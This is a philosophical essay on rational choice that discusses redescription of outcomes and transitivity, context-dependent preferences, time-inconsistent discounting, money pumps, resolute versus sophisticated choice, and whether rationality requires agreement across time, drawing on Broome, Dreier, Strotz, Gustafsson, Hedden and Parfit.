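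One answer is that feeling silly would spoil Maurice's evening, which he wants to enjoy, whereas Herb wants only a return, which his hatred doesn't affect. Because this answer relies on Herb's own aim, it would not work against someone who cared about the pairing of shares for its own sake. To criticise that person, we would have to say that the pairing is not worth caring about.

### Can a Humean use the test?

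David Hume claimed that it is not unreasonable to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on one's finger. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but holds that a set of preferences can be irrational if they are inconsistent with one another. An extreme Humean holds that even an inconsistent set is not irrational.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument against the moderate position. Maurice seems rational, so a defender of transitivity has to redescribe his outcomes. If she lets everyone redescribe outcomes at will, transitivity rules nothing out. If she sets a limit, she has to say that certain outcomes are the same, or that people must be indifferent between them. Either way, she is telling someone that he may not prefer one outcome to another, even if the preference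 fits with all his others, and a Humean cannot say that. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

James Dreier replied in 1996 that a Humean can keep transitivity without passing judgement on anyone's preferences. After we redescribe Maurice's outcomes, transitivity requires him to prefer a week at home that involves no cowardice to mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because staying at home is cowardly if mountaineering is available. But he can imagine the week at home without the cowardice and ask which he would prefer. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even under the finer description. Dreier adds that Maurice is irrational if he had not noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but did not care how mountaineering relates to staying at home.

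The proof allowed us to split the man's options by whether mousse was on the menu, but it gave him no reason to care about that difference. Following Dreier, we can ask whether it matters to him, when he eats brownies or pie, that he could have had mousse. If he says it doesn't, he regards the two kinds of brownies as equally good, and the two kinds of pie as well. But he prefers pie to brownies when mousse is off the menu and brownies to pie when it is on, so his preferences form a circle again.

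Mamou objects that the wrong people can pass or fail the test. He describes Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she becomes homesick. She would not prefer any kind of week at home to the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though she seems no less rational. Another woman, Alanis, is like Mauricette but values the relief of avoiding homesickness more than skiing. She passes the test, although Maurice's worry about cowardice has nothing to do with her circle.

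These cases show that we have to ask each person about the distinction she relies on. Mauricette needs to split "Rome", not "home", so we should ask whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying in. Presumably she would. Mamou anticipates this repair and thinks it too demanding, since an agent might have to check many imaginary comparisons before she could call herself rational. But the agent would need to check them only when her choices seemed to conflict.

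Filipović raises a more serious objection, which is that Herb can have the imaginary preferences too. He may well say he would prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, since what he hates is buying a Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. For any circle of choices, a person could have imaginary preferences that make the choices consistent. Some people lack those preferences and so violate Dreier's requirement, but we could never tell this from their choices. We would have to rely on what they say they would prefer in situations that cannot arise.

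Mamou defends the Humean differently. He argues that a decision theorist describing a problem assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. If an example offers bets on the colour of a ball, we assume that the agent cares about the money and gets no pleasure from the colour. Maurice cannot claim that the description with one "home" and the description with two are both complete. He is irrational if the first is complete, but not if the second is. Decision theory does not determine which is right, so on Mamou's view a Humean about decision theory neither permits nor forbids redescription. He leaves the question to a separate theory of representation, which does not yet exist.

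That theory of representation would have to deal with Herb. Filipović points out that the pairing of shares plainly matters to him, so a complete description of what he cares about would include it. If the theory excludes it anyway, it must rely on some further standard, and Broome can ask where a Humean gets that standard. Mamou concedes that a general argument against Humeans might succeed at that earlier stage. His reply shows that the axioms of decision theory do not themselves refute the Humean, but it does not explain how she can say that anyone has described his own options wrongly.

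Filipović thinks that every limit on redescription will run into one of two problems. If the agent's interests decide what counts as a different outcome, they decide both the list of outcomes and their ranking, so the two will rarely conflict. If something else decides, we need a substantive theory of what people may care about. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes, accept that Maurice's preferences are both intransitive and rational, and treat transitivity as a requirement only in some domains. This fits Maurice well, but we would still need to explain why transitivity applies to an investor and not to a holidaymaker. The obvious explanation is that how the alternatives are paired can reasonably matter to the holidaymaker but not to the investor, which is close to what Broome's principle was meant to capture.

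### Which properties may the description mention?

Dietrich and List want their model to explain choices. If it included the property of being x in K for every option x and context K, the explanation would always be that the agent prefers x in K to y in K. They therefore exclude such properties unless there is some special reason to include them, and admit only properties that could plausibly make a psychological difference to the agent.

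The restriction makes the model testable. If the list contains only size, politeness and the presence of chocolate, a small apple and a small plum that are both polite to take have the same properties, so a guest who always took the apple and never the plum would refute the model with that list. The model also allows an agent's concerns to change only when some property of the context changes. If two baskets without chocolate offered the same combinations of size and politeness, a guest who was polite at one and greedy at the other would also refute the model. An economist could then save it only by finding another difference between the occasions and adding it to the list.

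On this approach, Maurice and Herb differ in how widely their concerns apply, whether or not those concerns are reasonable. Cowardice can be a property of many acts, so if Maurice cares about it, we can expect him to dislike turning down a mountain for an evening at the cinema, and perhaps to dislike backing out of a fight. Herb's property, being Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, applies to one option in one context, so we can't use it to predict what he would do with shares in Toyota.

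But Herb could have a more general quirk. In another version of Filipović's example, he thinks that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. That is a foolish way to pick shares, but a person could think like that, and an economist predicting Herb's choices should take it into account. For the same reason, Dietrich and List let the model treat "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as separate properties, even though they apply to the same foods, because people may respond to them differently. Their restriction rules out explanations that explain nothing, but it isn't meant to determine which of an agent's concerns make sense.

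It also leaves room for several explanations of the same choices, some with constant concerns and some with shifting ones. To decide between them, Dietrich and List suggest using evidence other than choices, including what people say about themselves. They note that a person may know what she cares about when she chooses but not what made her care about it. William might tell us truthfully that he wanted the biggest fruit, without mentioning the chocolate.

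They also explain why we should not define the options as bundles of properties from the start. An economist does not know in advance how the agent will perceive the options. And in a perfectly good sense, the guest rejects the same slice of cake that he would have taken from a fuller plate. If we described it as two different slices, we would lose the fact we wanted to explain.

### Letting the agent decide which changes are faults

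Another proposal is to consult the agent's preferences about her own preferences. Suppose someone wants company on some days and to be left alone on others. We could treat this in three ways.

We could call the change in her wish for company an error, in which case we should either settle on whether she wants company or disregard the wish. We could instead say that she wants a certain amount of company in an average week. Seeing friends on Friday and avoiding them on Sunday would then serve a single steady preference. Or we could say that she really wants something else, such as to feel connected to other people, and that company is a means to it. In that case she should be willing to give up her friends if a drug produced the same feeling.

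Each treatment goes wrong if we apply it to every variation. If we call every variation an error, she will have hardly any preferences left. If we treat every variation as a change in what she values, we count even her bad moods as values. If we always look for a deeper want behind the variation, we may reduce her to one or two simple wants and treat the rest of her life as replaceable.

We can't use consistency to choose among the three, because each of them makes her consistent. This proposal uses her higher-order preferences instead. If she wishes she didn't keep withdrawing from people, her Sundays are a lapse, but if she is glad to be someone who needs both company and solitude, they are part of what she values. Her higher-order preferences may also be more complicated than either of these. For example, a person whose favourite film depends on her mood may want to keep having moods,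 but with more control over them and fewer of the worst ones.

The proposal explains why William differs from the magistrate who is strict in court and lenient at home. He is trying to be polite and would be glad if chocolate had no effect on him, while she approves of being a different sort of person in court. The proposal also suits a Humean, since it relies only on what the agent herself prefers. The drawback is that Herb would count as consistent if he were content to choose shares by their pairings and did not mind what he lost by it.

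But higher-order preferences can vary with context too. The proof did not depend on whether the options were fruits or ways of being, such as "losing my inhibitions". If William approves of losing his inhibitions at the party and disapproves the next morning, he can say he has one attitude to losing them at a party and another to having lost them. We could ask which of these attitudes he would prefer to have, but his answer might depend on when we asked.

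This is not a problem if his approval is steadier than the desires he is judging. William may disapprove of his greed before the party, after it, and even while he reaches for the banana, and then we need not go up another level. But if the smell of chocolate also makes him pleased to be greedy, his approval changes with the same trigger as his choice of fruit. To side with his judgement the next morning, we would need a reason that did not come from his preferences at either time. We might say, as Broome could, that the smell of chocolate does not make manners matter less.

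## When an agent's valuations conflict across time

William may be pleased with his greed while he is at the party and ashamed of it the next morning. Both attitudes are about the same event, but he holds them in different contexts. To compare them, we need to distinguish the context in which he judges from the context of the event he judges. Let v_c(x, d) be the value that an agent in context c gives to x happening in context d. For both of William's attitudes, d is the party, while c changes from the party to the morning after.

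Many apparent conflicts disappear once we separate c from d. A woman looks for food at noon, when she is hungry, and turns it down at two o'clock, when she is full. It may seem that she has stopped valuing meals. But suppose that she values them as follows:

| | A meal when she is hungry | A meal when she is full |
|---|---|---|
| Judging while hungry | 9 | 1 |
| Judging while full | 9 | 1 |

The two rows are the same, so whether she is hungry or full, she thinks a meal is worth having when she is hungry and hardly worth having when she isn't. This is a single conditional value, so her valuations don't conflict. Someone who only watches her eat learns just the top left and bottom right numbers, which differ but concern different events, eating when hungry and eating when full.

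Her valuations conflict if there are two contexts in which she ranks the same outcomes in opposite ways. More exactly, there must be contexts a and b, and outcomes (x, d) and (y, e), such that

v_a(x, d) > v_a(y, e) but v_b(x, d) < v_b(y, e).

Only the order matters. If hunger doubled the value she gave to everything, her rankings would stay the same.

Suppose an agent shops while hungry and picks a cream cake over an apple to eat after dinner tomorrow. When tomorrow's dinner is over, she would rather have the apple. She has reversed her ranking of the same two outcomes, but if she forgot how full she would be, she had a false belief about tomorrow and may have valued the same things all along. Her valuations conflict only if she would have picked the cake even knowing how she would feel.

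By this test, the magistrate who is strict in court and lenient at home need not be in conflict. On the bench she presumably still thinks it right to be lenient with her children that evening, and at home she doesn't regret the sentences she passed. The woman who is frank on Monday and gentle on Tuesday may also agree with herself on both days about how to treat each friend. But on the day before the party, William ranks a polite apple there above a greedy banana, and once he smells the chocolate, he reverses that ranking.

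We can't remove William's conflict by including an option's context in its name. The name "the greedy banana at the party" already includes the context, and it refers to the same outcome on both days. If we went further and distinguished "the banana at the party, as judged the day before" from "the banana at the party, as judged at the party", nobody could ever be said to regret anything, because their later judgement would never be about the thing they chose.

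The test needs more evidence than a choice function usually contains. William's choices at the party don't show how he ranks those options at other times, unless he sometimes chooses in advance, for example by asking a friend to keep the chocolate at the other end of the table. Otherwise we have to rely on what he says and on signs such as regret.

### Desires that are conditional on their own persistence

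Sometimes it is unclear what a past valuation was about. Suppose that in the afternoon someone wants to swim when the moon rises, but when it rises she no longer wants to. Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that a desire like this may be conditional on its own persistence. Perhaps she wanted to swim only if she still wanted to at moonrise. If so, her valuations agree, because both in the afternoon and at moonrise she gives little value to swimming at moonrise without wanting to.

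Philippa Foot's man, who stops wanting to go home just before his train leaves, is probably like the swimmer. Parfit explains that many desires work this way because we often want something only because we expect to enjoy getting it or to be upset if we don't. Once the desire has gone, we would neither enjoy getting the thing nor be upset to miss it, so it is natural to want it only if we will still want it when the time comes.

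Other desires are not conditional in this way. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares when she does. If people expect death to be the end of them, their wishes about what happens afterwards can't be conditional on persisting either.

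Once he has forgotten the stranger, he is indifferent to her success rather than opposed to it. A conflict appears when the lost desire competes with a present one. In another of Parfit's examples, he spends fifty years working and paying to save Venice. Throughout, he wants Venice to be saved, and wants to be one of its saviours, whether or not he goes on caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If he used to rank giving money to Venice in his old age above spending it on whatever he might want by then, and now ranks them the other way round, he has a diachronic conflict. The swimmer also wanted something and then stopped, but she has no such conflict.

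So to apply the test to a lost desire, we have to ask what the person wanted to happen if she lost it. People often haven't thought about this, in which case there may be no definite answer about whether they are in conflict.

### How a steady disposition can produce a conflict

An agent can have the same disposition every day and still reverse her rankings, so her valuations can conflict across time without any change in her dispositions.

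Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers the weight he gives to the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. If the weight depends on the date being his birthday, it will stay the same as the date approaches, but if it depends on how far away the date is, it will probably grow. In the notation above, d is fixed at September 26 while c takes successive dates.

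A growing weight is not yet a conflict, because the weight of other future pleasures grows too. What matters is whether one overtakes another. Suppose that Nora values future sums of money by the rule

value = amount / (1 + delay in days),

and compares 60 on day 10 with 100 on day 12. On day 0 she values the smaller sum at 60/11, about 5.5, and the larger at 100/13, about 7.7. On day 10 the smaller sum is available at once, so she values it at 60, while the larger is two days away and she values it at 100/3, about 33.3.

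| Judging on | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Day 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Day 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Day 9 | 30 | 25 |
| Day 10 | 60 | 33.3 |

She switches on day 8, two days before the smaller reward. Her disposition has not changed, because she applies the same rule every day. On any day she would prefer 60 now to 100 in two days, and 100 in twelve days to 60 in ten. But on day 0 the extra two days of waiting reduce the value of the larger reward by only about 15 per cent, while on day 10 they reduce it by two thirds.

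According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, psychological experiments suggest that people and other animals often discount the future in a way that reverses their preferences over time. Its example is a woman who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers to spend the money on one last indulgence.

Strotz proved that an agent is safe from these reversals only if she discounts at a constant rate, which means that she values a sum at

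amount × k^delay

for some fixed number k. Each day that passes then divides the value of both rewards by k, so it can't change their order. If k is 0.9, the agent prefers 100 on day 12 throughout, and on day 10 she values it at 81 against 60. If k is 0.7, she prefers 60 on day 10 throughout, and by then the larger sum is worth only 49 to her. She is very impatient, but she never disagrees with herself.

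To avoid reversing her preferences as rewards get closer, an agent must reduce a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra day's wait, so that n days multiply it by k^n, where k is constant. If an extra day made a bigger proportional difference when it was close than when it was far off, then for some pair of rewards a day apart, she would prefer the later one from a distance and the earlier one close up. If the difference were bigger far off, she would reverse in the other direction.

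Strotz considers a man who spreads a fixed stock of wealth over his life. He makes the plan that is best by his present weights, follows it for a while, then reconsiders and finds that another plan is now better, even though everything has turned out as he expected. Strotz calls him "a different person with a new discount function", but adds that the new function is the old one moved forward in time. Both descriptions fit Nora, who has reversed her valuation of two particular rewards while following the same rule.

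### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Conflicts like these can cost the agent money. Suppose Clara has a ticket to a loud concert on the last Saturday of the month, and a dealer has a ticket to a quiet recital on the same evening. When Clara is at home, she would rather spend that Saturday at the recital, and when she is out with friends, she would rather spend it at the concert. Each time she moves from one context to the other, the dealer offers to swap tickets with her for a fee of 1. At home she pays 1 for the recital ticket, and the next day, out with friends, she pays 1 to get the concert ticket back. After ten swaps she holds the ticket she started with and has lost 10.

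This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves her with a sure loss. Nora is also vulnerable to one, and it needs only a single reversal. Suppose that on day 0 she holds a promise of 60 on day 10. A dealer offers to replace it with 95 on day 12. She values the new promise at 95/13, about 7.3, and the old one at about 5.5, so she accepts. On day 10 he offers her 55 in cash to cancel the deal. She now values 95 in two days' time at only 31.7, so she accepts again. She gets 55 on day 10, when she would have received 60 if she had kept the original promise.

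Whether Clara and Nora lose money depends on how they plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) takes the distinction between naive and sophisticated choice from the economists Robert Pollak and Peter Hammond. A naive agent starts on the plan that is best by her present valuations without asking whether she will keep to it. At home, Clara's best plan is to pay once for the recital ticket and refuse every later offer. The next day, her best plan is to pay once for the concert ticket and then refuse all further offers. If she is naive, she makes ten such plans, pays once under each, and loses 10 in total.

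A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and takes them into account now. Suppose Clara knows there will be ten offers and she will be with friends for the tenth. If she doesn't have the concert ticket by then, she will pay to get it. So she will end up at the concert whatever she does at home, and buying the recital ticket would only waste money. She refuses every offer and loses nothing. Nora can foresee that she would accept 55 on day 10. The dealer's first offer therefore amounts to exchanging 60 for 55 on the same day, so she turns it down.

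Strotz calls this strategy consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. His alternative is precommitment, where the agent prevents her later self from departing from the plan or attaches a penalty to doing so. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he would have earned interest by being paid sooner. He thinks people would precommit more often if uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities didn't give them a reason to keep their options open.

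Precommitment can also lead to a kind of loss. Suppose that on day 10 Nora can choose between 60 that day and 100 on day 12. On day 0 she foresees that she will take the 60. By her valuations on day 0, she would give up as much as 29 of the 100 to make sure she waits. If someone offers to bind her for a fee of 5, taken out of the later sum, she accepts and receives 95 on day 12. She could have had the full 100 that day if she had waited without being bound.

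Resolute choice would save her the fee. A resolute agent, in a sense due to the philosopher Edward McClennen, keeps to the plan she has adopted even if she would have chosen differently without it. Nora resolves on day 0 to wait, and on day 10 she waits. The approaches compare as follows, if Clara gets her first offer at home and someone offers to bind Nora for 5:

| | Clara, after ten offers | Nora |
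|---|---|---|
| Naive | the concert ticket, 10 lost | 60 on day 10 |
| Sophisticated | the concert ticket, nothing lost | 95 on day 12 |
| Resolute | the recital ticket, 1 spent | 100 on day 12 |

Resolute choice stops Clara paying again and again, but it favours whichever context she happened to plan in. If the dealer had first approached her when she was with friends, she would have resolved to keep the concert ticket. Strotz suggests trusting the decisions people make about the future from a distance, when no immediate satisfaction is at stake. That supports Nora's plan on day 0 over her inclination on day 10, but it doesn't help Clara, because neither of her contexts is further from the Saturday than the other.

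It is also unclear how an agent can be resolute. On day 10 Nora would rather have the 60. If she waits anyway, she acts against her preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If adopting the plan changed her preference, she avoids the problem only by giving up the valuation that caused it. If adopting the plan left her unable to take the 60, she could bind herself for free, and we should have listed that among her options on day 0.

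She might instead care about keeping to her plans, in which case taking the 60 would have the further drawback of breaking one. Gustafsson replies that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply. This reply is weaker against agents whose reasons still apply. Nora adopted her plan because 100 is more than 60, which is still true on day 10, although how much she minds waiting has changed.

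Some philosophers think that a rational agent does give plans this kind of weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's view that she should consider how she will see things when the plan is complete, and should normally avoid changes she will regret. If Nora would wish on day 12 that she had waited, that counts in favour of waiting. McClennen and David Gauthier go further. They hold that if a way of deliberating best serves an agent's concerns, it is rational for her to do what it requires, even when that particular act does not best serve them.

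Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a hard case for Gauthier and McClennen. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. By the time you are due to drink it, you will already have the money or have missed it. They say that if you did well to adopt the plan of drinking the toxin, you should drink it, which many people find incredible. But your valuations need not conflict across time, because both tonight and tomorrow you would prefer to have the money and not drink. The puzzle is a reason to doubt that resoluteness is always rational, but it doesn't show that Nora should abandon her plan, since what she would gain by waiting is still to come.

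*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality applies to actions one at a time and so doesn't require resoluteness.

### What a sure loss proves

Philosophers have mostly used money pumps to argue against preferences that go round in a circle, as Maurice's do. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a university has offered a man a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, which he prefers to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. The dean lets him switch from the full professorship to the assistant one, then to the associate one, and then back to the full one, and takes a $20 bribe each time. The man ends up with the original offer and has lost $60.

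If he knew what was coming, he could take the assistant post and refuse to go on. Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works even against someone with foresight. In the dean's version, the dean first offers to confirm the man's full professorship for $20 and end the meeting. If the man refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post. If he refuses that, the dean will offer him the assistant post, and if he refuses that, he keeps the full professorship without paying.

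The man reasons backwards. At the last stage he would take the assistant professorship, because he prefers it to the full one. So at the second stage he would be choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would take the associate one. That makes his choice now one between a full professorship less $20 and an associate professorship. He prefers the first, so he pays $20 for a full professorship he could have kept for free by refusing three times.

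Paying is sensible given the man's preferences, and Gustafsson doesn't criticise it. He concludes instead that the preferences are irrational, because their structure puts the free option out of reach. Gustafsson assumes that the man knows the whole series of offers in advance and keeps the same preferences throughout. The man's v_c doesn't vary with c, so his valuations don't conflict across time, and he can't blame his loss on a later self with different values.

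Clara's preferences change with her context. Gustafsson says that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising one's preferences, so we can't simply apply his conclusion to her. He relies on the same point in answering Brian Hedden, who compares the victim of a money pump to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players may be rational even though they reach a result that each likes less than another they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, while the agent in his examples wants the same things at every stage. But Clara wants different things at home and with her friends, so Hedden's comparison may fit her. If it does, her loss doesn't show that she is irrational in either context.

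Her loss shows that the exchanges serve her badly by every standard she has. In both contexts she prefers having the concert ticket and her 10 to having the concert ticket alone. If she can see the exchanges coming, she has a reason in either context to prevent them. But that reason doesn't favor the concert over the recital or the reverse, and she could stop the losses just as well by avoiding the dealer. Avoiding him wouldn't resolve the conflict either, because Nora's valuations on day 0 and day 10 would be just as opposed if she kept her 60.

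An agent that ends up with less than it could have had is not always at fault. Gustafsson imagines someone who can accept ever larger sums of money for as long as she likes, but must give it all back and pay a penalty if she never stops. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later, yet there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less. He concludes that letting someone exploit you is a sign of irrationality, but forgoing a sure benefit is not. Nora's fee of 5 is harder to classify. She pays for a reward she could have had for free, but she does get something for the fee, because without it she would take the 60.

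A series of payments that brings someone back to where she started isn't necessarily a loss. A commuter pays a fare to get to work each morning and another to get home each evening. After five days she is back where she began and ten fares poorer, and a record of her payments would look just like Clara's. But she has had five days at work and five evenings at home, which is what she was paying for. Her valuations don't conflict, because at breakfast she already wants to be home by the evening, and at her desk she is glad she came in. Clara gained nothing from holding the recital ticket for a day, because it was useful only on the Saturday.

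The difference would be obvious if each of them could buy the whole series in advance. Many commuters do this with a season ticket, but Clara would not pay 10 in advance for ten exchanges, whether she was at home or with her friends. If her tickets had been passes she could use every night, she might have wanted loud music on the evenings she was out and quiet music on the others, and the exchanges could have been worth the money.

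## Whether rationality requires agreement across time

Two flatmates who share their money could lose it to the ticket dealer just as Clara does. If one preferred the recital, the other preferred the concert, and they took turns answering the door, they would pay for repeated swaps and end up with the ticket they started with. We might think them badly organised, but we wouldn't call either irrational for disagreeing. Clara's case seems worse because both preferences are hers, and philosophers dispute whether that should matter.

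Parfit describes a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises*, 2016). He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

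Suppose that at fifty he is a conservative and asks her to revoke the document. He still knows everything he knew at twenty-five, including about the peasants. At twenty-five he preferred that they have the land, and now he prefers to keep it, so he has a diachronic conflict. We can ask whether he has been irrational at any point, and whether either self should have given way to the other.

### Rationality at a moment

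In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that the nobleman at twenty-five and at fifty are rationally related in the same way as two different people. On his view, the attitudes a person ought to have at a time never depend directly on her attitudes at other times. Her past can affect what she ought to think now only by affecting her present state of mind, for instance by leaving her with a memory. Her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times also play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

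One of Hedden's arguments uses puzzles about personal identity. A machine in New York scans a woman, vaporises her body, and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is now one of these women, both or neither. But if the woman in Los Angeles learns something new, we can work out what she ought to believe from her evidence, without deciding who she is. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality should not refer to personal identity. A rule that requires her to fit her new beliefs to the ones she held yesterday does refer to it, because we can't apply the rule until we know which beliefs were hers.

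His other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. For example, a coin toss sends a traveller to Shangri La by the mountain road. If she had come by sea, the guardians would have replaced her memories with false ones of the mountains. While on the road, she is certain that she is in the mountains. Once she arrives, she should be only half confident that she came that way, although she has learned nothing new. She would have the same apparent memories in either case, and her earlier certainty gives her no reason to be certain now.

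Both arguments are about belief, and Hedden says his paper discusses only belief. The first is less convincing when applied to what people care about. If the woman in New York is deciding whether to save for the old age of the woman in Los Angeles, she may well think it matters whether she will be that woman. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) held that personal identity consists only in certain other facts, and that the traditional conception of prudence is therefore indefensible. But those facts include psychological connections, such as shared memories and intentions, which are usually much stronger between one person's earlier and later selves than between strangers. Hedden objects that such connections have no bearing on what is true, so they can't affect what anyone should believe. They could still affect what the woman in New York should care about.

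Hedden describes a physicist called Frank who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning, a third at lunch and a fourth at tea, without getting any new evidence. Frank is plainly irrational, while delegates at a conference who hold the same range of views may not be. Hedden attributes this difference to their evidence, not to the fact that Frank is one person. The delegates have different evidence from one another, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day, and Hedden thinks people with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs. On this view, Frank goes wrong at the particular moments when he holds a belief that his evidence doesn't support.

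If the reasons for giving away the land are better than the reasons for keeping it, then the nobleman too is making a mistake at fifty, and we can say so without mentioning what he thought at twenty-five. But nothing determines whether Clara should prefer loud or quiet music. If neither of her preferences is a mistake when she has it, she isn't at fault in the way Frank is.

### Who is to blame for a foreseeable loss?

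*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) adapts Parfit's case to show how a change of values can be costly. A left-wing man of twenty knows that he will be right-wing by middle age, and that he will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At sixty, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, and the two gifts would cancel out. At twenty he prefers to sign no matter what he will do later, and at sixty he prefers to give no matter what he did before. So he gives away the whole inheritance and achieves nothing, although at both ages he would rather have made neither gift than both.

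Hedden rejects the argument that the man's preferences must be irrational because they leave him no way to act as he should. According to that argument, he ought to make each gift, given what he prefers at the time, but he ought not to make both. Hedden replies that "make both gifts" isn't something anyone ought or ought not to do, because it isn't an option at any one time. He defends this with the example of a hiker who comes to a swollen creek. Wading across would be her best course, and she could in fact do it, but she seriously doubts that she can, so she is not irrational if she looks for another crossing. Hedden infers that an agent's options must be things she can do and believes to be entirely under her control, and that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He thinks only decisions satisfy all of these conditions.

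A man of twenty can decide to sign the contract and never give to the right. Whether he should decide this depends on whether he thinks he will stick to it. If he thinks he will, but signs and puts off deciding whether to give to the right, he is irrational at twenty. If he thinks nothing he decides now will affect what he does at sixty, he can sign at twenty, give to the right at sixty, and be rational both times. His loss is then a misfortune, like that of the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

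This doesn't excuse every set of preferences that leads to a loss. Hedden suggests that circular preferences may be irrational because there cannot be more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A. We could then criticise the preferences a person holds at a single moment, even if no one had made money from them.

Parfit's nobleman does better than the man in Hedden's version because the nobleman can bind himself. On Hedden's view, it is rational for him to do so at twenty-five, given what he values then, and equally rational for him to ask for his land back at fifty, even though the two choices conflict.

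If Hedden is right, we need to explain why it seems foolish to pay for a swap and then pay to reverse it. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, compares two game show contestants, of whom only the first seems irrational. The first slightly prefers a beach holiday to a skiing holiday, and puts a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday. Moments later she changes her mind, takes the skiing holiday and loses the voucher. The second bets on which box contains the holiday she wants, loses the bet, and takes the other box without the voucher.

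Doody argues that she can seem irrational without having abandoned an intention, since she may only have predicted what she would want. It was reasonable to put the voucher where she did as long as she thought she was no more likely than not to change her mind. He thinks she seems irrational because she could have hidden her bad luck by taking the box with the voucher, and people have a deep-seated desire to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves. Fickleness is unflattering because people don't want a teammate whose behaviour is hard to predict. If he is right, our sense that she is irrational doesn't show that her choices must agree over time, although she may be acting against something else she wants.

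Podgorski (2016) argues against Hedden that some rational requirements apply to processes that take time, such as reasoning. If someone starts a proof, loses the thread and writes down a conclusion about something else, it is natural to criticise how she got from one step to the next. Hedden has replied that such requirements may exist but would derive from more basic requirements on what people think at particular times. Clara's preferences don't change through bad reasoning, so neither position determines whether she must settle on one kind of music.

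### Prudence and planning

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a person's future reasons already give her reasons to act. Someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to take lessons now, even if she has no present desire to learn. Nagel thought that when she judges in Rome that she has reason to speak Italian, she is committed to the tenseless judgement that there is a reason for her to speak it at that time. If that judgement is true when she arrives, it was also true six weeks earlier. Someone who accepted it only on arrival would be dissociated from her own future, as if it belonged to someone else.

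On this view, Hedden's comparison with two people is incomplete, because a person has a prudential reason to care about herself at other times, but no such reason to care about strangers. The young nobleman should therefore consider that he will be cold and hungry at fifty if he keeps nothing for himself. Nagel went on to argue that other people's reasons also count for us, which makes the two cases more alike again.

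It is less clear that the nobleman should take account of his future belief that land belongs with the old families. He now thinks that this belief is false and that holding it would make him a worse man. Someone who expects to become a bigot has no obvious reason to save money now for the bigoted campaigns he will later support. Nagel's argument is strong when applied to future needs and pleasures, but the nobleman's conflict is about ideals. To count a future ideal as a reason, he would have to see some merit in it now.

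In *Prudence*, Bricker separates whether someone was prudent from whether his life was good. If a man devotes himself to getting rich, we may disagree about whether his life was good and still agree that he was prudent, because we judge his prudence by his own concept of the good. To judge the nobleman this way, we would have to choose between his concept of the good at twenty-five and at fifty.

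Bratman's argument starts from the fact that we can't think everything through afresh at each moment. We therefore settle some questions in advance, make further plans that depend on the answers, and let other people rely on them. Intentions that lapsed with every change of mood would be useless for this, so a planning agent has reason not to reconsider them without good cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of project, discussed by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, that shows why this matters. Someone writing a book will often prefer to do something else. No single lost morning would prevent her from finishing, so we might find nothing to criticise in any one of them. But if she did something else every time she preferred to, she would never finish the book.

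This argument favours keeping a plan through changes of inclination. It gives the nobleman less reason to keep his plan at fifty, because he no longer accepts his grounds for making it. If he remains a conservative, he will regret keeping the plan, not dropping it, so Bratman's advice to avoid changes we will regret gives him no reason to keep it. If the peasants have married and built houses relying on his promise, he does have a reason to keep it, because of what he owes them. He would have that reason even if he had made the promise last week.

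### Weighing past, present and future selves

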